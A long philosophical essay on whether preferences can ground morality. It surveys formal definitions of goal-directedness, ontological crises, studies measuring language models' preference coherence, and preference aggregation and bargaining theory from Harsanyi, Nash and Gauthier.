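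We might let her own judgment decide, and most people would accept it if she said that staying up was a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values, and she may give one answer at breakfast and another at midnight. If she calls staying up a mistake at both times, a defender of the preference view can say that she ought to have gone to bed. If her answer depends on when we ask, the defender has to favour one of her judgments over the other, and can't tell which to favour from her behaviour or her brain.

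## Which exact definitions of preference have been proposed for intelligent agents?

To infer what the typist wants from what she does, we have to assume something about how she acts on her wants. One response is to build that assumption into the definition of wanting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit something with goals if we can predict it well by supposing that it has them and pursues them sensibly. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict what something will do from its make-up and the laws of physics.

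*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A program that plays the board game Go is better described as wanting to win, because that description is short and predicts a great deal, while the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers that look arbitrary. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to stay near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

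If Dennett is right, Martin wants the £200 as long as assuming that he wants it is a good way to predict what he does, and we needn't look for anything further behind his behaviour. But "a good way to predict" is vague, and several researchers have tried to quantify it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that links what it has just met to what it does next. An "agent" has a goal and usually makes one of the best available moves towards it, with some rate of error. If both explanations start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule:

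P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device reacted only to its last move and to whatever was in the next cell.

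| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The third result is encouraging for applying the method to people, because the triangle counted as having a goal even though it was clumsy. The blue balloon was so hard to reach that even a slow route to it was unlikely to be an accident.

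The results depend heavily on which agents Orseau and colleagues include. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device explanation was far better if agents never changed goals, but allowing occasional changes made the agent explanation far better. When the triangle followed the walls, it counted as a device, but "stay away from walls" was not one of the four goals it could have had.

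They also depend on the observer. If we ignore computing time, we can describe any agent as a device by adding a short program of fixed length that works out the agent's best moves, so describing it by its goals saves very little. If we count computing time against devices but not against agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalizing agents, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. This is reasonable in a theory of prediction, but it would be strange if whether Martin wanted anything depended on how fast his observer's computer was.

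*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a similar approach that uses no utilities and treats a system as if it were trying to make a single goal event as likely as possible.

### How strongly does behaviour point to a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a particular goal and ask how well it predicts what something does. They use the noisy-choice formula, with whichever level of consistency, β, fits the behaviour best. Then they compare the formula's predictions with random guessing:

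goal-directedness = average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability the formula assigns to the action the agent takes, and n is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, we add up the results.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting formula also gives that action a probability of 0.8, so the average of ln p is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

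A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this is easy to correct by making the score negative if the agent does worse than chance. They also prove that the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

Other properties of the measure make it a poor definition of what someone wants. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four, and gave the agent the best possible policy each time. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked strongly directed at those squares. By the same reasoning, a man who always buys milk at the nearest shop seems to want milk from that shop, though he would be just as happy with milk from any other.

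The measure also has trouble separating means from ends. Suppose Ruth can affect whether the cleaner gets her money only by posting the wallet. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues then implies that, by this measure, Ruth's behaviour is at least as strongly directed at getting the wallet into the post as at getting the cleaner her money, even though Ruth doesn't care about the post for its own sake.

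Finally, on this definition, nothing can be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. This is sensible if we are worried about what an AI system might do. But a prisoner may want above all for his daughter to be happy, even though he can do nothing about it, and an ethics based on preferences would surely count that wish.

### Kosoy's score

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a definition that compares all possible goals at once. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent has the utility function U is proportional to this score:

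score(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / P(U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. P(U) is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well by U as the agent does. So a goal U scores highly if it is simple and the agent is unusually good at achieving it.

Suppose we are comparing three explanations of what somebody does:

| Goal | Length | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score |
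|---|---|---|---|
| A simple goal that the agent pursues well | 10 bits | 1 in 2³⁰ | 2^(−10) ÷ 2^(−30) = 2²⁰ |
| A goal tailored to fit the agent's behaviour | 60 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 2^(−60) ÷ 2^(−50) = 2^(−10) |
| A constant goal, by which everything is equally good | 1 bit | Certain | 2^(−1) ÷ 1 = 2^(−1) |

The simple goal is about a billion times as probable as the tailored one, even though the agent scores higher on the tailored one. The constant goal fits any behaviour, but this doesn't raise its probability, because every other policy scores equally well on it.

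The score is also low for the suggestion that Martin wants the opposite of what he seems to want and always fails to get it. Reversing the simple goal might add one bit to its length. But nearly every random policy would achieve the reversed goal at least as well as Martin does, so the reversed goal scores only about 2^(−11).

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what an agent wants. Kosoy argues for the opposite conclusion in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research, but she relies on the kind of assumption that their theorem shows to be necessary. The theorem allows any planner at all, while her score assumes that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, so she hasn't refuted the theorem. Her assumption is fairly mild, since the agent only has to do much better than chance, and most people already make it about one another.

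In base-2 logarithms, the simple goal scores 30 − 10 = 20 and the tailored goal scores 50 − 60 = −10. We can also use the score to judge whether something is an agent. If no goal scores above about zero, talking about goals doesn't help explain what the thing does. A table meets the goal of being exactly as it is extremely well, but a goal that only this table satisfies would take an enormously long description.

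### What the score leaves open

A goal's length depends on the programming language. In a language where the simple goal took 50 bits and the tailored goal only 20, their scores would be 2^(−20) and 2³⁰, so the tailored goal would score far higher. Mathematicians usually aren't troubled by this, because changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters when the lengths are enormous, but it can determine which of two short goals scores higher, such as "Martin wants the money" and "Martin wants not to be poor".

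The choice of random policies matters just as much. Suppose a random policy picks each action by tossing a coin, and Martin makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. A 60-bit program might generate all of them. The goal "do exactly what this program says" would then be about 60 bits long, but only one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰ would match it, so its score would be 2⁴⁰. This useless explanation would beat the 10-bit goal in the table, and its score would rise as Martin made more decisions.

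Kosoy's later version avoids the problem by comparing a goal's length with that of the shortest program that achieves it equally well. The goal of doing exactly what Martin does is about as long as the program for doing it, so the comparison gives that goal no advantage. But nobody can compute the shortest program for an arbitrary task, so this version defines what it is to have a goal without giving us a way to find out Martin's.

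Even then, the answer might not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's behaviour is optimal for two utility functions, the two must be nearly equivalent. She later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true. She expects only extremely capable agents to have definite goals, and people are far from ideal agents.

The agent's boundary is a further choice. Kosoy asks whether a person's outputs are the movements of muscles or the electrical activity at the edge of the brain, and whether they include inner speech. This may sound like a technicality, but it can decide what the typist wants. Suppose she stays up on five nights out of seven. If we toss a coin for each night:

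- The chance of staying up at least five times is 29/128, or 23%.
- The chance of going to bed on time at least twice is 120/128, or 94%.

If the two goals are equally simple, "stay up" is about four times as probable as "go to bed on time".

Now suppose that every afternoon she tells herself to go to bed on time. If we count each of these resolutions as an act, with the same weight as a night, then 9 of her 14 acts favour sleep and 5 favour staying up. A random policy would do at least as well for sleep 21% of the time, and at least as well for staying up 91% of the time. "Go to bed on time" is now about four times as probable as "stay up", though all we have changed is which of her acts we count.

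The boundary also extends over time. Kosoy wants an AI system to use a definition like hers to work out what its user wants and help the user get it. The system would go by the goals the user had before it began to influence the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. This is a sensible precaution against manipulation, but if the user learned something important from the system and came to want something different, the new preference wouldn't count.

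### When the things we want turn out not to exist

People state their preferences in terms of what they believe the world contains, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent was built to understand classical physics, so its goal is defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description of the world. It then has to decide what its goal means before it can make any plans. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an account of what exists.

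An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own sensations, which don't change when its theory does. But this would change what it wanted. Ruth wants the cleaner to have her money, and wouldn't be satisfied with a convincing fake letter of thanks.

De Blanc's own suggestion is to translate the new picture of the world into the old one. For each state s in the new picture, the agent works out the probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to each state t in the old picture, and then averages its old utilities:

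U_new(s) = sum over t of φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

It chooses the translation that lets each picture reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions about the results of actions and what the agent will see.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation his program found in ten runs matched the two ends of the old corridor with those of the new one, so the agent should still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

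The middle position is harder to translate because it had no counterpart in the old corridor. The translation treats it as the old second or third position, each with a probability of about 0.50. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, it would now value the middle one half as much as its favourite. This is one way to extend its old preference, but the agent could also have decided that the middle position was worthless. De Blanc admitted that his method was ad hoc, and it doesn't work for large, realistic models of the world.

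Preferences about things that don't exist are a serious problem for anyone who grounds ethics in what people would prefer if they were fully informed. Suppose a widow wants her husband's soul to be at peace, and full information would convince her that there are no souls. Once fully informed, she might want people to remember him kindly, or she might want nothing further for him. Brandt's proposal to give people all the relevant facts assumes that their preferences will still be about something afterwards. If they aren't, facts and logic don't determine what should replace them.

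In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose that agents should value computations instead of physical states. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, would care whether the universe carries out the computations involved in simulating diamonds, whatever the universe is ultimately made of. This would let it keep its goal when its theory of physics changed. Kosoy said the approach put a bizarre constraint on what an agent could value, but she later reported a solution that seemed satisfactory. The approach also works only for things that we can describe as computations, and the peace of a soul would be hard to describe that way.

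### Measuring preferences in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much easier to question than people because researchers can ask them the same thing thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly made models choose between pairs of possible outcomes, drawn from 510 descriptions in 30 categories, including religion, global politics and power-seeking. They reported that the choices were stable and transitive enough for a utility function to represent them, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent.

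In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took statements from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, a statement that a law protects people who criticise their government could become one in which the protection is patchy or much more secure. They checked the resulting sets of seven versions and kept 100 sets. They then had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, alternating the order in which the two options appeared. A model passed for a given set and comparison statement if it never chose a stronger version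 less often than a weaker one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 versions tested was 59.5%. The models understood the ladders, since they chose the higher step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, which counts against what Mazeika and colleagues found. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

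A model fails the test if its curve has even one small dip. Most of the failures were small, and on average a curve that never fell fitted the models' choices very closely. A model also passes if it rejects all seven steps every time, which may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed unusually little as the steps improved. The results therefore show that these models' preferences are less orderly than a utility function requires, but not that the models choose at random.

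Pass rates also varied widely by topic. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training data. If so, a model's inconsistent answers about religion may combine the views of many people.

Some apparent preferences may only be habits of answering. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) reports a test in which 16 models judged whether using a tool would be wise. All of them leaned towards caution, and rephrasing the question without reversing it made almost no difference. But when the researchers reversed the question in three ways, only seven models still leaned towards caution every time, and four switched every time. Those four had probably been favouring a particular answer, such as "no", rather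 than caution about tools. The models were judging tool use, not values, and their answers to the reversed questions were noisier. Even so, anyone who measures a model's values by asking it questions needs to rule out the same effect.

None of this makes language models very different from people. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also gave answers that changed with the question, and nobody concludes that they wanted nothing. A more important difference is that a student who chooses a bet gets to play it, while a model that says it prefers one world event to another does nothing to bring that event about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any fixed pattern of behaviour is perfectly goal-directed towards itself, so measuring how strongly a language model's text is directed at producing that text would tell us little. Better evidence would come from what models do when they can affect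 the outcomes they were asked about.

### What a preference view needs from a definition

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that researchers who look for an exact definition of preference are often trying to define the wrong thing. They call an approach to AI "preferentist" if it treats human preferences as basic. This could mean that values consist of preferences, that we should learn about values from preferences, or that AI systems ought to satisfy preferences. They reject the assumptions that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function and that rational agents have to do so. They think a utility function leaves out much of what people mean by "kind" or "unfair", and puts values on one scale when they may have no common measure.

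A defender of the preference view can accept most of this. Ruth's concern for the cleaner can help make it right to return the wallet even if no utility function describes Ruth. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that maximising expected utility doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The same is true of all three formal definitions. Gibbard's coherent Caligula would do extremely well on them, because cruelty is a simple goal and he pursues it with great skill.

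That is no objection to the definitions, which were meant to identify goals, not to approve of them. The preference view most needs them to explain when people go wrong by their own standards. On all three definitions, a mistake is a departure from whichever goal best fits the agent's behaviour. If the typist stays up late five nights a week and we count only what she does at night, her mistakes are the two nights when she went to bed on time, though she would say the mistakes were the other five.

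Kosoy argues that when we ask what an AI system ought to do for us, we already assume that we have more or less well-defined values. This is her general reply to people who doubt that humans have definite goals. She compares talking about such values to talking about the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can do without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

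The comparison works well for most people's opposition to murder, which would count as a preference under any reasonable definition, but less well for the typist. The uncertainty about the sun's centre is tiny compared with the distances astronomers care about, whereas the two accounts of what the typist wants lead to opposite advice about tonight. Choosing between them means deciding whether her afternoon resolutions count as part of what she does, and none of the definitions settles that. If we count them because we think she would be better off asleep, we are relying on a view of what is good for her that didn't come from her preferences.

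## Can agents with different preferences arrive at a common morality?

Even if we knew exactly what each person preferred, people would still prefer different things. Anyone who wants to base a shared morality on preferences has to derive it from conflicting ones.

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, one participant compared morality to a market price, which arises indirectly from people's preferences, through their dealings with one another. Suppose three people would pay up to £90, £70 and £40 for a bicycle, and three others would sell theirs for no less than £30, £50 and £80. At any price between £50 and £70, two bicycles change hands. Every buyer would like a lower price and every seller a higher one, so the price isn't what any of them prefers. But it is still a fact that buyers can get wrong, like the price of a diamond.

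Moral rules could arise the way prices do. Everyone in a queue wants to be served next, but they follow a rule that lets only one of them go next. However, a hungry man with no money has no effect on the price of bread, and a morality that worked like a price might give no weight to people with nothing to trade.

Another commenter, Perplexed, proposed the fair bargain among all agents. The bargain must be Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better unless somebody else did worse, but this condition requires very little. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) imagines an unfeeling billionaire who walks past a homeless girl in winter. Buying her a coat would leave him slightly worse off, so the condition doesn't require it. Perplexed's proposal therefore depends mostly on what "fair" means. We could define it exactly by adding up everyone's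 preferences, or by working out what people would agree to if they bargained.

### Adding preferences up

Preference utilitarians arrive at a common morality by adding up everyone's preferences. Tomasik argues for this by starting with a universe without life, where nothing matters. Then one being appears, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers. Tomasik suggests that it is right "in some quasi-universal sense" for Chris to build them. Dorothy appears next, and her only goal is to prevent domino towers. If she cares twice as strongly as Chris, her goal should get twice the weight, so there should be no towers. Extending this to everybody gives preference utilitarianism.

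The step from Chris to Dorothy is doubtful. While Chris is alone, his own preference is also the total of all preferences, so we can't tell from the example which of these made it right for him to build. Once Dorothy arrives, a relativist can say that towers are good relative to Chris and bad relative to her, without saying whether they are good overall.

The argument also assumes that we can tell when one person cares twice as strongly as another. Suppose that Ann and Ben have inherited a field, which neither can use without the other's consent. They could plant an orchard on all of it (X), plant half and keep half as pasture (Y), or keep it all as pasture for Ben's horses (Z). The first two columns of numbers give their utilities:

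| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers tripled | Sum with Ann's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **30** |
| Y | 6 | 5 | **11** | 21 | 23 |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 8 | **24** | 8 |

The best option is Y, Z or X, depending on how we scale each person's utilities. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so tripling a person's numbers doesn't change what that person prefers. We could therefore know all of Ann's and Ben's preferences and still not know which sum of their utilities to use.

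### Harsanyi's theorem

As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took adding up for granted. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had rejected the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable utilities. The economist John Harsanyi revived it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem, as stated by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, has three assumptions:

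1. Each person's ranking of options, risky ones included, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which says what is better from the moral point of view, obeys them too.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for somebody, it is strictly better overall.

It follows that some weighted sum of people's utilities represents the overall ranking. For Ann and Ben:

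W = a × u(Ann) + b × u(Ben), where a and b are positive

Roughly, the proof works like this. By the third assumption, an option's overall value depends only on its utilities for Ann and Ben. A coin toss between two options gives each person a utility halfway between the utilities of the two options. By the second assumption, the toss's overall value must also be halfway between theirs. The same holds for every other mixture, and only a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities behaves like this.

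The theorem doesn't determine a and b. All three sums in the table satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, though they rank different uses of the field first. So he showed that a moral ranking of this kind must add up people's utilities, but not how much of Ann's utility is worth one unit of Ben's.

People also dispute the assumptions. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. If giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the second assumption implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss seems fairer. The third assumption is hard to accept for people who care about equality. Suppose we can compare utilities, and a gamble will give one person 10 and the other 0, with equal chances. Each of them expects 5, so both prefer the gamble to a certain 4.9 each. Harsanyi's assumption then makes the gamble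 better overall, although it is sure to leave one of them with 0.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even if overall good is a sum of utilities of this kind, that doesn't make it a sum of well-being, which is what utilitarians wanted to add. Greaves replies that before decision theory, nobody had given "well-being" a precise enough meaning for it to differ from utility in this sense, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". A defender of the preference view can perhaps do without well-being, but still needs to measure strength of preference, and these utilities do that only for people who neither like nor dislike gambling itself.

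### Comparing one person with another

We all compare how much different people would enjoy something. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of a man who can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that such comparisons have no scientific meaning, because nobody can observe another person's mind.

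Different theories require different comparisons between people. Adding utilities requires comparing gains and losses, but not levels. If we add 10 to all of Ben's numbers, every sum rises by 10, so Y still has the highest total. John Rawls's maximin principle, in the version that uses utilities, favours the option whose worst-off person is best off, so it requires comparing levels. On the original numbers it favours Y, where the worse-off person has 5. If we add 10 to Ben's numbers, it favours X, where both people have 10.

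Harsanyi thought that Robbins and others had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utility. He argued that people differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect these causes with utility in everyone. We know little about these laws, so we will make mistakes, but a comparison has to be meaningful to be mistaken. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless. For example, if a group of people claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art that leaves him cold, he may never find out whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

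Since nobody knows the laws, Harsanyi suggested in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that we imagine being in each person's position, with that person's attitudes, and ask which position we would prefer. He compared this to a historian with strong political views trying to describe the past objectively. He expected most of us to reach similar answers because people have similar basic desires, such as those for health, security and friendship.

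That seems right about the girl's coat and the billionaire's money, but it is less clear that it lets preferences alone settle moral questions. When Ruth imagines being Ann with an orchard and then Ben with his horses, the preference between them is Ruth's. If a neighbour makes the same effort and reaches the opposite preference, Ann's and Ben's preferences don't show whether Ruth or the neighbour has made a mistake.

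Several other methods would fix the scale:

- *Just noticeable differences.* Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit. But this measures happiness, not how strongly people prefer things.
- *Equal ranges.* We could give each person's worst option 0 and best option 100. Y then wins with 122.5, against 100 for X and for Z. But suppose there is a fourth option, useless to Ann, that would ruin Ben and is worth −92 to him. Compared with ruin, X, Y and Z are now all nearly the same for Ben, and X wins with 192. The winner has changed because of an option that nobody wants. If we use the best and worst outcomes *possible* in a life, we get Tomasik's case of a being whose life can contain only 62 or 63 cookies. The extra cookie would count as much as saving someone else from torture.
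- *Chance of being each person.* Harsanyi also proposed that we choose as if we had an equal chance of being anyone. Tomasik asks why the chances should be equal, and not proportional to brain size or power.

Most people's answer to Tomasik's question, that everyone matters equally, is itself a moral principle. Someone who doesn't already prefer to follow it can reject it without misunderstanding anybody's preferences.

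### Bargaining

Bargaining avoids comparisons altogether. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He then set conditions for the agreement they should reach:

- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If some other options disappear and the agreed one remains, they still agree on it.
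- If the situation is the same for both, they do equally well.

The result also must not depend on the arbitrary scales. Nash proved that only one rule fits. We take how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, and choose the option or lottery for which the product of the two gains is largest:

(u(Ann) − what Ann gets without agreement) × (u(Ben) − what Ben gets without agreement)

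Suppose the field goes unused if they don't agree, and both get 0. The product is then 6 × 5 = 30 for Y and 0 for X and Z, and no lottery gives a higher product. Tripling Ben's numbers triples every product, so Y still has the highest.

Nash's proof is short enough to follow in this example:

1. Since the scales are arbitrary, divide Ann's numbers by 6 and Ben's by 5. Y is now worth 1 to each of them, X is worth about 1.67 to Ann, and Z is worth 1.6 to Ben.
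2. On these scales, no option or lottery has a total above 2.
3. Imagine a larger set of options that is the same for both people, contains all the real ones, and has no total above 2. By the first and third conditions, they would agree on 1 each, which is Y.
4. Y is also available in the real situation. By the second condition, taking away the imaginary options changes nothing, so they agree on Y.

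People question the second condition most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution. We might, for instance, want both people to get the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Ann and Ben would then choose a lottery with a 1 in 41 chance of X and otherwise Y, which gives each of them about 61% of their best result. The difference from Nash's solution is tiny here but can be large in other cases, and we can't determine from preferences which axioms are fair.

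A bigger worry is that the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose Ben can get 4 on his own by renting pasture elsewhere, while Ann still gets 0. Y then gives Ben a gain of only 1. If a lottery gives Z with probability q and Y otherwise, the product of their gains is 6(1 − q) × (1 + 3q), which is largest when q is one third.

| Without agreement | What they agree on | Ann | Ben |
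|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | Y | 6 | 5 |
| Ben gets 4 on his own | Two-thirds chance of Y, one-third of Z | 4 | 6 |
| Ben gets 0 and wrecks Ann's garden, which leaves her at −6 | Five-sixths chance of Y, one-sixth of Z | 5 | 5.5 |

The last row involves a threat, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover such cases. Ann's and Ben's preferences about the field don't change across the three rows. Ann gets less in the second because Ben has somewhere else to go, and less in the third because he is willing to hurt her. This is a plausible prediction of what clever bargainers would do, but using it to decide what Ben owes Ann looks like a way of calling extortion fair.

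### Gauthier's reply

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known answer to this objection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As a contractarian, he took moral rules to be those that rational people would agree to for their mutual benefit. He held, in Lenman's phrase, that value is a measure of preference, so he couldn't appeal to an independent standard of fairness to rule out threats.

Gauthier instead limited which advantages people may use in bargaining. His "proviso" forbids anyone to improve their position by making another person worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Ben may not count what he gains by threatening Ann's garden, so they return to the first row and choose Y. He may still count the pasture he can rent, since renting it takes nothing from her.

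Gauthier defends the proviso by arguing that an agreement based on force won't last. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them willingly. The masters would save the cost of whips and guards, and the slaves would escape the whip. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, since only the whip made the terms attractive. Masters who want willing cooperation therefore have to offer terms that free people would have accepted.

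This is a good argument for masters who need cooperation more than control. Other masters can foresee what the freed slaves would do, and so keep the whips. Nothing in their preferences gives them a reason to accept the proviso. Most of us would still say they ought to accept it, but we would then be using a moral standard to decide which bargains count. The proviso also leaves the second row unchanged, and much of people's power over one another, like Ben's pasture, comes more from luck or inheritance than from threats.

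### Who is at the table?

Animals, babies and unborn people have no bargaining power. Tomasik notes that a morality of bargaining therefore gives them no weight of their own, and protects them only as far as someone with power cares about them. Gauthier largely accepted this, holding that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't cover animals, the unborn or people born with severe disabilities.

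Defenders of a morality based on agreement can point out that it would protect most babies, because people care about them and would insist on it. It would do little for a battery hen, whose owner gains from her misery and whose suffering few buyers think about. Even for babies, this is an odd reason to protect them, because it implies that a baby nobody loved would have no claim on us.

Adding up preferences does better, because it counts everyone who has them, powerful or not. But then we need to know which things have preferences. Thermostats are a borderline case, and a company pursues profit much as a consumer pursues what she wants. Tomasik thinks that when people talk about preferences they mostly mean those of conscious agents. He would still give a thermostat an extremely small weight, and would rather thwart ten million of them than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds.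 He doesn't feel that he cares about companies apart from the people in them. But if aliens wanted above all to calculate the digits of pi, he would give their goal some weight. He says it is "up to our hearts to decide" how broadly to extend the idea of preferences.

Whose preferences we count can settle a dispute before we add them up. Tomasik describes an argument between people who want to preserve wild nature for its own sake and people, like him, who think it contains too much suffering. If we count only the people, some compromise will probably come out best. If we also count every wild animal that would rather not be eaten alive, the animals' preferences far outweigh those of the conservationists, who may complain that he included the animals to get the result he wanted. We can't resolve this by asking what everyone prefers, because we would first have to decide whose preferences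 to include.

### Must a subjectivist satisfy preferences?

Even if we could decide whose preferences count and how much, someone who thinks that value depends on attitudes would not have to accept the total as the measure of what is good for society. In *Preferences in their Place*, Lenman argues that people who assume otherwise have confused a claim about what we are doing when we call something good with a claim about what is good.

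Lenman is an expressivist. He gives the example of Jones, who thinks it is wrong to electrocute sheep because it hurts them. On Lenman's view, Jones is expressing a preference about sheep. This doesn't commit him to satisfying preferences in general, and he may give no weight to the preferences of someone who enjoys electrocuting animals. A preference utilitarian has to give that enjoyment some weight, even if the harm to the sheep outweighs it.

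The same holds if moral claims state facts about what people prefer. Suppose that what is right relative to Ann is what she would prefer on reflection. Then she should follow the total only if, on reflection, she would prefer to. She might care more about her children than about strangers, or refuse to kill an innocent person however many others wanted it.

Lenman allows that there may be a political case for counting preferences, because a government whose citizens disagree about morals might have no better way to treat them as equals. But he compares this to voting. A majority can make it legitimate to adopt a policy, but nobody sensible thinks that this makes the policy right. Most people also don't want to settle some questions by counting. Lenman cites Donald Hubin's suggestion that people might pay to live in a society that doesn't decide certain issues by cost–benefit analysis, in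 which case the analysis itself would count against using it for those issues.

### How universal is the result?

Scope is the easiest of the four meanings of "universal" to rebuild from preferences. "Do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences" applies to every agent, and so does "Keep the terms that rational people would agree to", if we define the parties to the agreement broadly enough.

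Most people have never accepted either rule, so neither is universally accepted. If Ann and Ben actually agree to Y, they both accept it, but a hypothetical agreement shows only what they would accept in other circumstances.

Both rules depend on attitudes, since they would give different verdicts if people wanted different things. But in a large group they barely depend on what any *one* person wants, just as the price of a bicycle in a big city barely depends on any one buyer. This helps with the worry that the cleaner would lose her claim to the £200 if Martin stopped caring about her. Her own wish to have it back counts in the total whether or not he cares, and an agreement about lost property can protect her from people who don't.

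The remaining question is whether each agent has a reason to accept the result. The sum gives a reason to agree only to agents who already care about the total. If it favours Z, Ann gets nothing, and she could ask why she should agree without making any mistake in reasoning. A bargain does better because it offers each party something she already wants.

An agent who benefits from an agreement may benefit more by breaking it. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. If the first gets help today, he has nothing more to gain by helping the second tomorrow. Gauthier answered that reliable people are invited into more agreements, so people benefit from becoming someone who keeps them. This works only if others can tell fairly well who is reliable, and only for people who need those agreements. A Caligula with a loyal army can take what he wants from farmers without agreeing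 to anything or making any mistake in reasoning.
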